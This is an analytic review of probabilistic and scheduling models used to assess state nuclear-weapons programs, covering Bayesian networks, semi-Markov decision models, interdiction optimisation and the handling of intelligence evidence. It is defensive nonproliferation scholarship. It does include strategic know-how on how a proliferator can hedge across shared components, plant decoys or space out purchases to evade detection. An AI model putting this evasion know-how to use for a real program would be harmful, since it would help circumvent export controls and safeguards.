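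Freeman found that an organization's motives influenced its likely route more than its resources did, but that resources had more influence on whether it would succeed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an organization has a 6% chance of succeeding with uranium and a 3% chance with plutonium. More money and better engineers might double both chances, raising the total from 9% to 18%, but uranium would still be twice as likely as plutonium. If the organization instead wanted a different kind of arsenal, the chances might become 3% for uranium and 6% for plutonium, which would make plutonium the likelier route and leave the total at 9%.

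This finding counts against predicting a route from resources alone, though it describes the behavior of the network rather than of states. Freeman ran a few simple scenarios and checked that the results agreed with intuition, so the finding is reliable only if the network's probabilities are accurate.

Mella's 2011 version added dual-use goods, which have civilian and weapons uses and are subject to export controls. Attempts to buy these goods can leave records that analysts can use. Mella also calculated each country's technical capability, infrastructure and international connections from weighted national characteristics. He then used the network to explore how hypothetical technology transfers would change the prospects of four countries.

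In 2014 Elmore put this network inside a simulation called BANE (Bayesian Agent Based Modeling Nonproliferation Enterprise). *Bayesian Network Enviroment for Agent Based Modeling Proliferation Risk Analysis* (Elmore and Charlton, 2013) had outlined the idea. In the older versions, a user enters the evidence and reads the result, whereas in BANE simulated proliferators choose what to work on next and simulated defenders try to find and stop them.

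### Gates and shared components

BANE's network has well over a hundred nodes. One group describes the state, including the arsenal it wants (how many weapons, how powerful and how easy to deliver) and its skills, infrastructure and foreign connections. The other groups cover enrichment, reprocessing, weaponization and testing.

The enrichment group contains five methods: gas centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, aerodynamic, laser and electromagnetic. Elmore explains the group with a simplified tree, in which an OR gate joins the five methods and each method is an AND gate over its components. The full network has more OR gates under the AND gates, because a state can often make a component in more than one way.

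The five methods also overlap. Centrifuge, diffusion and aerodynamic enrichment all use uranium in the same process gas, so a state that masters the gas has made progress on all three. The laser and electromagnetic methods both need ion collectors. Other components, including some centrifuge parts, are used in only one method, so mastering them is progress on that method alone.

Early Texas A&M networks ran the arrows from components to routes. This left the components without parents and therefore independent of one another, so finding one did not change the probabilities of the rest. In a network for reprocessing, for example, detecting the gases that the process releases did not raise the probability that the state had spent fuel, which reprocessing requires.

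BANE runs the arrows from routes to components instead. Discovering one component raises the probability of a route that needs it, which raises the probabilities of the route's other components. In the simplest version, this effect is too strong, and one confirmed component can make all the others certain. Elmore prevents this with an extra node that reverses the parent's probabilities, and with "softening", which leaves some doubt about a node even when the evidence around it is strong.

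### When one component turns up

In Elmore's example of a state at the start of its program, the probability that it has a working enrichment method is 12.7%, and centrifuges account for half of that. Elmore's figures closely fit a simple rule. A state has every component that its method needs, and it has any other component about 10% of the time for some unrelated reason. Applying this rule to two discoveries gives the following probabilities:

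| Enrichment method | Before any evidence | After finding the process gas | After also finding a centrifuge-only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | 6.3% | 31.0% | 81.8% |
| Aerodynamic | 3.2% | 15.7% | 4.1% |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2.1% | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Electromagnetic | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Laser | 0.2% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| None | 87.3% | 42.7% | 11.3% |

Finding the process gas makes each of the three methods that use it about five times as likely and roughly halves the probabilities of the other two. It doesn't change the order of the three, because they all need the gas equally. Finding the centrifuge part raises the centrifuge method to 82% and cuts the aerodynamic method from 15.7% to 4.1%. The aerodynamic method becomes less likely because the six probabilities have to add up to 100%, even though nobody has found evidence against it.

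### Hedging

A state that doesn't yet know which method will work can start with the components that several methods share. Elmore calls this hedging. To illustrate it, Elmore had the software calculate the probability of every combination of four components: the process gas, ion collectors and two parts used only in centrifuges. That makes sixteen combinations. The two centrifuge parts have nearly identical figures, so the table below combines the cases in which the state has just one of them:

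| Other components | Neither centrifuge part | One of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.8% | 11.5% | 0.6% |
| Process gas only | 10.4% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Ion collectors only | 7.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Process gas and ion collectors | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The most likely result by far, at 58.8%, is that the state has mastered nothing. The next most likely is that it has mastered only the process gas, at 10.4%, followed by only ion collectors, at 7.3%. The probability that it has mastered only a given centrifuge part is 5.7%, slightly lower than the probability that it has mastered both parts and the gas. The AND gate causes this, since one centrifuge part is of little use without the rest.

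The two shared components have high figures because more methods need them, although Elmore reads the figures as a sign of hedging. Nothing in the table represents a decision to keep options open. By the 10% rule, about 6 of the 10.4 percentage points for the gas come from states that have no enrichment method but have the gas anyway. Most of the rest come from states that use diffusion or aerodynamic enrichment. An analyst who finds only the gas therefore can't tell whether a state is hedging, has already settled on diffusion, or has no program.

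Actual hedging occurs in BANE's simulation. In one run, the proliferator first works on the process gas and another input that the same three methods share. It turns to centrifuge-specific parts, which reveal its route, only once it is good enough at both. Until then, a defender has little evidence of which route it will take. Elmore also points out that shared technology tends to be basic, which makes it harder to link to a weapons program or a treaty violation.

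### What to watch and what to deny

Defenders in BANE choose their targets by mutual information, also called diagnosticity. When the state starts its program, the uncertainty about whether it can enrich uranium by any method is 0.55 bits. Elmore's calculations give the process gas a mutual information of 0.25 bits, so checking for it should remove almost half of the uncertainty. A part used only in centrifuges has 0.09 bits. Complete, working centrifuges have only 0.21 bits because, although finding them would show that the state can enrich, half of the states that can enrich would be using another method.

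The ranking changes with the question and the evidence. If the defender wants to know whether the state is using centrifuges, the 10% rule gives 0.19 bits for a centrifuge-only part and 0.16 for the process gas. Elmore also reran the calculation after the state had received several transfers of laser technology. The process gas fell from 0.25 bits to 0.02, while ion collectors rose from less than 0.01, near the bottom of the ranking, to 0.48, so a fixed list of goods to watch would have been badly out of date.

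Elmore also argues that a defender should try to deny the state a few necessary components instead of blocking everything. This is efficient when the components are joined by an AND gate, because one missing component stops the whole method. Governments can't ban all trade with possible nuclear uses, and they will find it easier to agree on a short list of components that costs their own companies little. Denial may also push the state toward a slower or more expensive route.

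Mutual information is a poor guide to what to deny, however, because it measures how much a component reveals about a program, not how much losing the component would hinder it. Emissions from a plant can reveal a great deal, but preventing them would only make the program harder to find. To choose what to deny, the defender has to look at the gates. On Elmore's starting figures, cutting off the process gas completely would lower the probability of enrichment from 12.7% to about 1.2%, and cutting off a centrifuge-only part would lower it to about 6.4%. Both figures assume that the state doesn't switch to another method. But the gas is harder to ban than the part, for the same reason that it is hard to link to a weapons program.

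A proliferator can undo much of the benefit of blocking one technical route by switching to another. In one BANE run, a defender notices suspicious exports and blocks the proliferator's work on one type of equipment for separating plutonium. The equipment is under an OR gate, meaning that any one of several types is enough, so the proliferator rebuilds its program around a different type. The defender lacks the resources to do more.

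### Simulated proliferators and defenders

Each time step in BANE represents roughly a month. A proliferator ranks the nodes by their mutual information with its goal and starts with the highest. If it lacks the resources for a node, or the risk of detection is too high, it tries the next one. It can also ask for help from other proliferators or from neutral agents, which may be companies, individuals or governments. Whether they agree depends on affinity scores from 0 to 10 in categories such as security interests, money, politics and religion. Two agents usually cooperate when both score at least 8 in the same category. The defenders then take their turn.

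Outside help can change the route. In one run, a proliferator works alone on plutonium and needs 86 steps to reach its goal of being able to build a weapon at short notice. In another, it starts the same way, but a supplier soon provides centrifuge parts, and the proliferator switches to enrichment and reaches the goal in 46 steps. Freeman's finding that resources matter less than motives in the choice of route may hold for general resources such as money and engineers, which help with every route, but not for centrifuge parts, which help only with enrichment.

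A defender can also make a proliferator less ambitious. In one of Elmore's scenarios, a proliferator that spends its whole budget has a 60% chance of technical success. When it accounts for the defender's likely response, the best it can achieve is 55%, and it spends only 83% of its budget.

How likely a program is to be discovered depends partly on whether defenders share what they know. Elmore gives an example with three steps toward a centrifuge program, whose individual chances of detection are 20%, 30% and 40%. If the defender's offices keep their findings to themselves, the model uses the largest of these figures, 40%. If they pool their findings, it uses

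$$D = 1 - \prod_i (1 - D_i) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.66$$

Sharing matters most against a state that is hedging, because each office may see only a basic component with an innocent explanation. The 66% figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the three detections are independent, and a state that is good at hiding one step is likely to be good at hiding the others. The more strongly the detections are correlated, the closer the true figure is to 40%, even with perfect sharing.

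### Deception

Freeman reported that the network can't account for deception or parallel weapons programs, and that its output is only as accurate as what the user enters.

Deception is a problem because the network treats each finding as certain. When analysts find a component, they set its node to "true". The network has no separate node for the purchase record or informant behind the finding, so analysts cannot enter the chance that someone planted the evidence.

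A few decoys can therefore greatly distort the estimate. Suppose a state with a secret centrifuge program openly buys two parts that only electromagnetic enrichment needs. By the 10% rule, the probability of an electromagnetic program rises from 1% to 50%, and that of a centrifuge program falls from 6.3% to 3.2%. The rule allows for components that a state has for unrelated reasons, but it assumes that they turn up independently, whereas a deceiver picks decoys that all suggest the same route.

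BANE's defenders are less well informed. They don't know about a program until they detect it, and even then they see the proliferator's network only after a delay. The uncertainty modules can add random error, which depends on how secretive the proliferator is and how good the defender's intelligence sources are. A detection also counts for less with each step and eventually for nothing, so a proliferator can space out its activities to keep defenders from linking them.

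These features represent secrecy fairly well, but not deception. The proliferators that Elmore describes can slow down, avoid risky steps or hide purchases in ordinary trade, but they cannot plant false evidence. The defender eventually sees their real network, although late and perhaps with random errors. Such errors can shift the defender's estimate in any direction, whereas a deceiver would shift it in a direction of their choosing.

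### Parallel programs

The network can't represent parallel programs because the enrichment method is a single node whose six possible values are the five methods and "none". The node can take only one value at a time, and no value describes a state that is using both centrifuges and electromagnetic separation. The node for the type of weapon has the same limitation. If a state has a 30% chance of succeeding with uranium and an independent 20% chance of succeeding with plutonium, it has a 6% chance of succeeding with both, but the node makes that chance zero.

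This matters because states do pursue several routes, as Iraq did with enrichment methods in the 1980s. In Elmore's simulation of the Soviet program, progress on plutonium lowers the probability of enrichment. Elmore considers this reasonable, reasoning that a state pursues plutonium at the expense of uranium. But a rich or frightened government may pay for both. The Soviet Union began building four large diffusion plants in 1949, the same year it tested its first plutonium weapon.

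The error also affects the search for evidence. Once analysts have confirmed one method, the probabilities of the others fall close to zero, and so does the mutual information of the components that only those methods use. Defenders who follow the model would then stop looking for a second program just when they have learned that the state is serious about the first.

BANE only partly solves this. Its proliferators can hedge and switch routes, but in the underlying network, raising the probability of one route still lowers the probability of the others. For Pakistan, which worked on both uranium and plutonium, Elmore plots the plutonium route on a separate graph. Giving each method its own yes-or-no node would solve the problem more thoroughly, but it would require larger tables. A component with five such parents needs 32 rows, while a component with one six-valued parent needs only six.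 The modeler would also have to estimate how often states combine methods, with few cases to learn from.

### The quality of the inputs

The table of discoveries above shows how much the inputs matter. After analysts find the process gas and a centrifuge-only part, the probability of a centrifuge program is 82% if states have such things for unrelated reasons 10% of the time. If the true figure is 30%, the same discoveries give only 40%. An industrial country with a large aerospace or chemical sector could easily have many dual-use goods. Mella's additions therefore give analysts more to look for, but each find may be weak evidence. A user who doesn't adjust the probabilities to the country will get false alarms.

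BANE needs many more inputs of this kind, including affinity scores, budgets, detection curves and the rate at which defenders forget. Elmore acknowledges that there are too few historical cases to validate even the underlying network. The uncertainty modules can randomly vary a proliferator's progress around its expected course, which gives a range of outcomes. But that range still depends on the same inputs, so it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

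## Estimating how far a program has come

Analysts who have worked out which route a country is taking still need to know how close it is to a weapon. A plain Bayesian network doesn't help much, because it gives the same probabilities whether the country bought a component last month or ten years ago. BANE advances in steps of about a month, but other models represent time more directly. One from Stanford University estimates how long a program will stay in each stage, and another from the Naval Postgraduate School treats the program as a schedule of tasks.

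### Waiting times and leaders' decisions

*Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons* presents the Stanford model, which embeds a semi-Markov decision process in a Bayesian network. A basic Markov process moves among a fixed set of stages, and its next move depends only on its current stage, not on how long it has been there. In a semi-Markov process, the time spent in a stage can matter, and each move can have its own distribution of waiting times. In a decision process, someone also makes choices that affect the moves or the waiting times.

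Suppose a country needs six years on average to produce its fissile material. If the process has no memory, the chance of finishing within the next year is always 15%, whether the work began last month or nine years ago. This is hard to believe of an industrial project. A more realistic waiting time might fall anywhere between four and eight years with equal probability. The country then has no chance of finishing in the first four years, but if it is still working after six, it has a 50% chance of finishing in the seventh. In general, if T is the waiting time and F(t) is the probability that T is at most t, the chance of finishing within a further time s is

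$$P(T \le t+s \mid T > t) = \frac{F(t+s) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

The Stanford model also estimates what each of the country's leaders would do with the program, given domestic politics, foreign relations and security threats. This matters because slow progress can have political causes. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that the leader is pushing the program at full speed and a 30% chance that the leader has secretly shelved it. If six years pass and the country clearly has no material, the probability that the leader is pushing falls to 54%. The chance of success in the seventh year is then 27%, instead of the 50% it would be if the leader were certainly pushing. After seven and a half years without success, the probability that the leader is pushing falls to 23%.

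Those figures hold only if analysts would always notice success. If they would miss it half the time, the probability that the leader is pushing falls only to 64% after six years with no detected success, and there is a 21% chance that the country already has its material.

The paper applies the model to Pakistan. Caswell's Stanford dissertation, *Analysis of national strategies for combating the proliferation of nuclear weapons* (2010), combines the same two methods and contrasts Pakistan with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Caswell concludes that the framework can accurately represent both histories. Fitting a known history is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because a modeler who knows the outcome can choose waiting times to match it.

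Pakistan's history shows why a model of this kind needs to include the decisions as well as the stages. According to Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Pakistan started its program in 1972 and decided twice in the 1970s to speed it up, but it didn't produce weapons-grade uranium until 1983. It slowed the program in 1989, when its leaders agreed that they had enough to deter an attack, and sped it up again in 2007, with effects that American newspapers reported in 2009. Pakistan also took some steps out of order, since it could deliver a bomb more than ten years before its nuclear tests in 1998.

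Koch therefore distinguishes a program's stage from its pace. Foreign analysts may eventually observe a new stage, but a decision to change the pace is secret and takes months or years to produce visible results. An estimate based only on the last visible stage will be out of date after such a decision.

The Stanford researchers also use their approach to choose a response. *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program* takes Iran as its example and looks for the strategy with the lowest total cost, including the cost of its consequences. In a separate Iran case, Caswell combines military, diplomatic and economic measures and tests how much the best choice depends on who is likely to lead the country, which foreign analysts often cannot estimate well.

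### The program as a schedule

In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) of the Naval Postgraduate School group divide the work of producing a first small batch of weapons into tasks. They estimate the time, labor, energy and money each task needs, both at normal speed and at a faster, more expensive one. They base these estimates on physics, chemistry and industrial engineering rather than the records of past programs.

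Managers have planned large projects this way since the late 1950s. The table below applies the method to a small example, a company opening a laboratory. Slack is how late a task can run without delaying the opening. The last two columns show how long an opponent could hold up each task and how much that would delay the opening.

| Task | Must wait for | Months | Slack | Possible delay | Effect on opening |
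|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Draw up plans | – | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B. Put up the building | A | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C. Obtain equipment | A | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| D. Train staff | – | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| E. Trial run | B, C, D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The longest chain of dependent tasks, A-B-E, takes 19 months. This is the critical path, and it determines when the laboratory can open. If the company pays to finish the building three months early, the laboratory opens only two months earlier, because the company then has to wait for the equipment.

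The opponent's best target here is the equipment, even though it isn't on the critical path. Delaying it by nine months uses up its two months of slack and postpones the opening by seven. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* to counter military planners' usual assumption that the best targets are critical tasks. The best pair of targets can also be surprising. Once the equipment is delayed, delaying the building as well achieves nothing, but delaying the plans adds two months.

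Real projects have too many combinations to check by hand, and the country can react. Brown and colleagues therefore solve

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\;T(x,y)$$

Here x is the opponent's choice of tasks to delay, y is the country's choice of methods and of tasks to speed up, and T is the completion time. The country chooses after seeing the delays. Reed's 1994 master's thesis, *Models for proliferation interdiction response analysis*, proposed an earlier model of this kind, but according to Brown and colleagues it left out the country's ability to switch enrichment methods or pay for faster work.

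Their example is an invented, medium-sized developing country with power reactors, good universities and a modern chemical industry. Left alone, it finishes in 260 weeks, or five years. Two well-chosen delays extend this to 356 weeks if the country doesn't notice them, and to 348 if it does and adjusts. In another set of runs, one delay brings the total to 316 weeks, two to 350 and four to 368, so additional delays add much less.

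The effect of the delays is less certain than it appears from these figures. An earlier thesis from the same group, *How to Optimally Interdict a Belligerent Project to Develop a Nuclear Weapon* (Skroch, 2004), also starts from 260 weeks but gets 340 with secret delays and 324 with visible ones. Secrecy therefore lets the opponent delay the project by 16 more weeks in Skroch's version, compared with 8 in the later one.

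A schedule can also help analysts estimate progress, within limits. If they learn that the laboratory's equipment has arrived, they can infer that the plans are finished, but little else. The laboratory could open in 3 months if the building is finished and the staff are trained, or in 15 months if construction hasn't started.

### Uncertain durations

A schedule built from fixed durations looks more reliable than it is and is usually too short. Suppose the building and the equipment are each equally likely, independently of the other, to be ready three months early or three months late. Their average durations haven't changed, but the expected opening moves from month 19 to month 20. The trial run has to wait until both are ready, so having one ready early often saves no time.

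*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* treats task durations as random and lets the opponent either fix a plan in advance or adapt it as the project unfolds. To keep the problem solvable, it assumes that the durations are memoryless, which a semi-Markov process does not require.

*Nuclear Weapons Latency* describes a tool developed at Texas A&M University that uses a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which markers move forward as tasks finish and each task takes a random amount of time. Nurym (2021), in *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case*, uses the tool to calculate how long India needed to get enough plutonium for its first nuclear explosion and how long it needed to make a weapon.

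The tool rests on three assumptions, which *Nuclear Weapons Latency* calls simple: the country has decided to proliferate, analysts know the network of tasks, and they can estimate how long each task takes. But the Pacific Northwest network is meant to estimate the first, and the Texas A&M route networks are largely meant to estimate the second. Errors in those estimates carry over into the timetable. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan (2010) objects that technical work on how fast countries could build a weapon often ignores the political factors that strongly affect whether they can.

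### How long real programs took

The historical record supports Sagan's objection. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts 17 projects whose leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, Hymans finds that only three succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open when he counted.

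| | Years to a first weapon |
|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' country, left alone | 5.0 |
| The same, with four delays | 7.1 |
| Successful projects begun before 1970 | about 7 |
| Successful projects begun since 1970 | about 17 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the schedule model calculates the earliest possible finish and assumes a country that already has a good industrial base. But the gap is still very large. Four deliberate delays add about two years in the model, while the later successful projects took ten years longer than the early ones, even though much of the science was public by then.

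Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to management. In the early projects, scientists and engineers controlled their own work. Many later projects were run by governments whose leaders interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over skill. Lack of money is a poor explanation, since Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans also thinks inspections and export controls contributed little, because they were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had started well before. China was poor and in political turmoil, but it fits his explanation because the head of its project protected the experts from politics, and they finished in nine years, three years ahead of schedule.

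Koch also finds that institutions matter, but measures decisions instead of outcomes. The dissertation uses a Cox model, a regression for the rate at which an event occurs over time:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k}$$

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate, the x terms are characteristics of the country, and each β measures how strongly a characteristic raises or lowers the rate. A β of 0.7 means that a one-unit increase in the characteristic roughly doubles the rate. Koch finds that whether a country starts a program depends most on its experience with reactors and whether it has a rival with nuclear ambitions. Once a program exists, decisions to speed it up depend much less on outside threats. Countries are more likely to speed up if their nuclear agency is independent and less likely if civilian control over the military is weak.

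If Koch is right, the disputes and rivalries in the Pacific Northwest network may help predict which countries start a program but are of little use for predicting how fast they will go. The Stanford model can include domestic influences, which probably deserve most of the weight once a program is under way. In later work, Koch also gives international constraints a larger role than Hymans does, and describes them as tightening in 1965 and again in 1975. The two explanations are hard to separate with seventeen cases, because most of the later projects had both tighter constraints and weaker institutions.

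The choice of cases also affects the averages. Hymans mostly follows Singh and Way's coding but leaves out Argentina, which they list as pursuing a weapon from 1978 to 1990, arguing that it never had a weapons project. Including it would make the later record three successes in eleven, which hardly changes the pattern. Leaving out all the failures would be much more misleading. Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026) compares North Korea with nine countries, all known or alleged to have had nuclear weapons. That group is sensible for studying a country that already has the bomb, but using it to estimate how long a new program will take would leave out every program that never finished.

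### Pauses, reversals and outside help

The assumption that fails most often is that a program advances steadily and without outside help. At least six of the ten later projects ended without a weapon, and Pakistan, which did build one, changed pace four times and had Chinese help. The Naval Postgraduate School's schedule allows for delays, but not for the country losing interest in building a weapon.

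Allowing for abandonment changes the results a good deal. If a government has a 10% chance of giving up each year, a five-year project has a 59% chance of finishing and a 17-year project has a 17% chance. Delays also become more valuable. Stretching the five-year project to 6.7 years, as two delays do in the model, lowers its chance of finishing from 59% to 49%.

But outside pressure can also make a government more determined. Skroch cites Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a successful example of setting a program back, but Hymans argues that the reactor was not a genuine proliferation threat and that the attack prompted Iraq's secret weapons project. A schedule model can represent the bombing only as lost time, while a semi-Markov decision process could represent both the destroyed facility and the change in the leader's decisions. Perkovich's *Could Anything Be Done To Stop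 Them* (2006) finds no "magical moment" in the public record when a single covert action could have ended Pakistan's program, which suggests that searching for the best task to delay also has limits.

Foreign help is difficult to model because it can advance or hinder a program. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* cites Soviet help to China in the 1950s and later Chinese help to Pakistan as cases where secret assistance gave a program a start. Iraq, by contrast, came to depend on foreign suppliers that Hymans describes as unreliable and exploitative. Help may also save less time than expected. In the model by Brown and colleagues, buying fissile material shortens a country's program only from 260 weeks to 208, because much of the other work proceeds in parallel.

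A semi-Markov model can include pauses, returns to an earlier stage and jumps past a stage with foreign help. But each of these needs its own probability and distribution of waiting times. Only three programs have succeeded since 1970, so modelers would have to get most of those numbers from experts.

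## Turning reports, images and sensor data into evidence

The examples so far have assumed that analysts know whether a country has ordered certain equipment or put a fence around a new site. In practice they have a newspaper article, a customs record or a satellite photograph, and someone has to decide whether it justifies setting a particular node to "true". If that decision is wrong, the result will be wrong even if the network's probability tables are good.

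At the Pacific Northwest laboratory, Baker, Barr and colleagues (2013), in *Research towards a systematic signature discovery process*, divide the work into three steps:

$$\text{events} \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \text{measurements} \xrightarrow{\;\eta\;} \text{features} \xrightarrow{\;\delta\;} \text{labels with probabilities}$$

For a suspicious site, the event might be the construction of a guarded building, the measurement a satellite photograph, and the feature "double fence". A Bayesian network performs only the last step, from features to labels such as "civilian" or "weapons-related". Baker and colleagues consider the middle step, from measurements to features, arguably the hardest. This step discards most of the data, which can easily include the details that would have revealed a rare event.

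### Searching and rating with BACH

The laboratory's program for this work, BACH (Bayesian Analysis of Competing Hypotheses), is named after a method in which an intelligence analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then uses plus and minus signs to mark whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts each explanation. Valtorta, Dang and colleagues show how to redraw such a table as a Bayesian network, with one group of nodes for the explanations and another for the evidence. Probabilities replace the signs, so strong evidence can count for more than weak evidence.

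Coles and colleagues loaded an early version of their propensity network into BACH and tried it on six African countries. Experts found the resulting ranking of the countries generally reasonable. Two researchers separately wrote internet searches for the network's nodes, then merged their lists. For fissile material, for example, the search was "availability of fissile material" plus the country's name. A researcher ran the searches from BACH and rated each piece of evidence for reliability and bias, considering its relevance, factual basis, source, author and date. An article in an academic journal counted as more reliable than a blog or a local newspaper. BACH then recalculated the probability of each of the five propensity levels. In their account of the trial, the team don't explain how a rating changes the probabilities.

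The wording of the searches probably affected the results. A search for "latent nuclear weapons production capability" mostly returns pages that discuss such a capability, including speculation, and few that offer evidence against it. The published list also has no search terms for neighbors' nuclear capability, the indicator that the laboratory's experts ranked first for motivation.

Coles and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst may not have applied the criteria consistently. They report that a repeat of the trial gave similar results, which they take as a sign that the method is robust to differences in personal judgment. Although a repeat can reveal careless ratings, it can't reveal a bias in searches or criteria that both trials shared.

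### When one country has more evidence than another

The researchers found a great deal about Nigeria and very little about Gabon. They also lacked subscriptions to some academic journals. To measure how much the evidence had changed a probability, they used a ratio that simplifies to the new probability divided by the old one:

$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

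For Nigeria, the largest such ratio at any propensity level was 1.76, and the final probability of "very high" propensity was 35%. For South Africa, the figures were 2.12 and 42%. Dividing each probability by its ratio gives about 20% in both cases, so the network apparently assigned every country a 20% chance of "very high" propensity before any evidence was entered.

This makes the comparison between countries unreliable. A country about which the analyst found nothing would stay at 20%, higher than the final figures for Ghana (18%), Senegal (16%) and Gabon (12%). It would seem more worrying than those three only because nobody had written about it. Gabon's largest ratio was 1.13, so its result stayed fairly close to the starting point.

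Heavy coverage of a country creates a different problem, because many articles may repeat a single report. Suppose the report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Counted once, it raises a probability from 20% to 33%. If five websites repeat it and the analyst enters all five as separate evidence, the probability rises to 89%.

A network could at least show its users when evidence is scarce. *Applying Bayesian Belief Networks in Rapid Response Situations* (Gibson, Leishman and Van Eeckhout) describes the Integrated Knowledge Engine, or IKE, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory. IKE calculates how far the answer could still change as analysts collect more evidence. It also reruns the calculation many times with slightly different probabilities to show how uncertain the result is. In an invented example about identifying an animal, the leading answer has a probability of 42%, give or take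 34 percentage points. A ranking of countries would look much less precise if it included margins that wide.

### What "80% certain" means

Analysts are often unsure whether a report is true. IKE lets them enter a percentage for each possible value of a node instead of choosing one. If an analyst is 80% certain that a country has ordered suspicious equipment, the program sets the node to "true" in 80% of its repeated calculations and to "false" in the rest. For a hypothesis H and an observation E that the analyst believes with certainty q, the result is on average

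$$P = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The other method is to add a node for the report, below the node for the thing reported. Gibson and colleagues call this added node a "noisy observer". Its table gives the chance of such a report when the equipment orders are real and when they are not.

The two methods can give very different answers. In the earlier example, 35% of states with a weapons program placed such orders, as did 7% of states without one, and the prior probability of a program was 2%. Confirmed orders raise this to 9.3%, and confirmed absence lowers it to 1.4%. Entering 80% certainty therefore gives 0.8 × 9.3% + 0.2 × 1.4%, or 7.7%. Now suppose instead that the source reports orders 80% of the time when they are real and 20% of the time when they are not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of

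$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.65}{0.8 \times 0.07 + 0.2 \times 0.93} = \frac{0.41}{0.242} \approx 1.7$$

and the probability of a program rises only to 3.3%.

The right answer depends on what the analyst means by 80%. If the analyst has already allowed for how rare such orders are and is still 80% sure that this one is real, 7.7% is correct. If the 80% describes only the source, 3.3% is correct, because real orders are so rare that this source would produce about three false reports for every true one. Reliability ratings like those in BACH mostly describe the source. Gibson and colleagues noticed that experts express uncertainty in different ways and tried to give each expression a clear meaning.

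An observer node would also let users of the Texas A&M networks enter the probability that someone planted a purchase record. They would still have to estimate that probability, and a deceiver will plant false evidence where analysts are most likely to trust it.

### Several small models instead of one

By 2013, after several years of work on large networks, the Pacific Northwest group was building a set of linked smaller ones (Gastelum, Whitney and White, 2013, *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information*). Some assess a whole state and others a single site or facility, and analysts can use them separately or together. According to *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment*, the models also cover engineering topics and can combine text, images, sensor output, and audio or video recordings.

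The change lets each model use the experts and data that suit its topic, so a reactor engineer doesn't have to fill in tables about alliances. Gastelum and colleagues also expected the set of models to help researchers identify gaps in their data, which would be useful for countries like Gabon.

But separate models make it easier to count the same evidence twice. Suppose one photograph of a guarded site goes into both a facility model and a state model, with a likelihood ratio of 3 in each. Counted once, the photograph raises the probability of a program from 2% to 5.8%. If an analyst combines the two results as though they were independent, the probability rises to 15.5%. A single network can avoid this by representing the photograph as one node, while linked models need someone to track which evidence each has used.

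One of the small models, described in *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models*, assesses whether open-source information about a nuclear facility is consistent with its declared use. Experts chose what to consider, including the facility's location, security and safety features. For instance, a building declared as a university laboratory would look odd if it stood in a remote desert behind two fences. This is easier to assess than whether a state wants a weapon, because analysts can compare the building with many ordinary laboratories. The answer is also less informative, because a mismatch could mean secret military work unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a state can misuse a plant that looks exactly as declared.

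The laboratory built these models for non-experts, so the documentation of the declared-use model also serves as training material. One test of such models is whether they help non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts. The 2013 work applied this test to a model that predicts how likely a country is to participate in the international nonproliferation regime. The laboratory's public summaries of the 2013 and 2014 papers don't report the number of participants or the results for either model.

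Such a test would show whether a model passes on expertise as intended, but not whether the experts are right. High agreement can also be misleading. If experts consider 90% of facilities consistent with their declared use, a non-expert who always answers "consistent" will agree with them 90% of the time. A good test would include many doubtful facilities and a second group of non-experts working without the model.

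### How well people combine reports

An analyst could also read all the reports and estimate the probability directly, without a network. Carr (2008), in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence*, tested how well British military officers do this. In the first experiment, thirteen army officers imagined advancing on an enemy outpost that had a 50% chance of having been reinforced. They estimated how likely various reports would be in different circumstances, and Carr built a separate network from each officer's estimates. The officers also directly estimated the probability that the outpost had been reinforced, given reports of armored vehicles, anti-tank weapons and mortars.

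After one report, the officers' direct estimates were on average close to those of their own networks. After two or three reports, the direct estimates were too high. Carr thinks the officers failed to allow for the overlap between the sightings. In a second experiment with ten officers, nine said that even an ordinary outpost would have anti-tank weapons, so seeing some should hardly have changed their minds. The gap between the direct and network estimates still grew with each report.

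Another explanation is that the networks were too simple. Carr describes no direct links between the three kinds of weapon, so the networks may have treated the sightings as independent once it was known whether the outpost had been reinforced. The officers may have reasonably thought that a small outpost might have one of these weapons but was unlikely to have all three. Carr accepts that the officers may have pictured the situation differently from the network.

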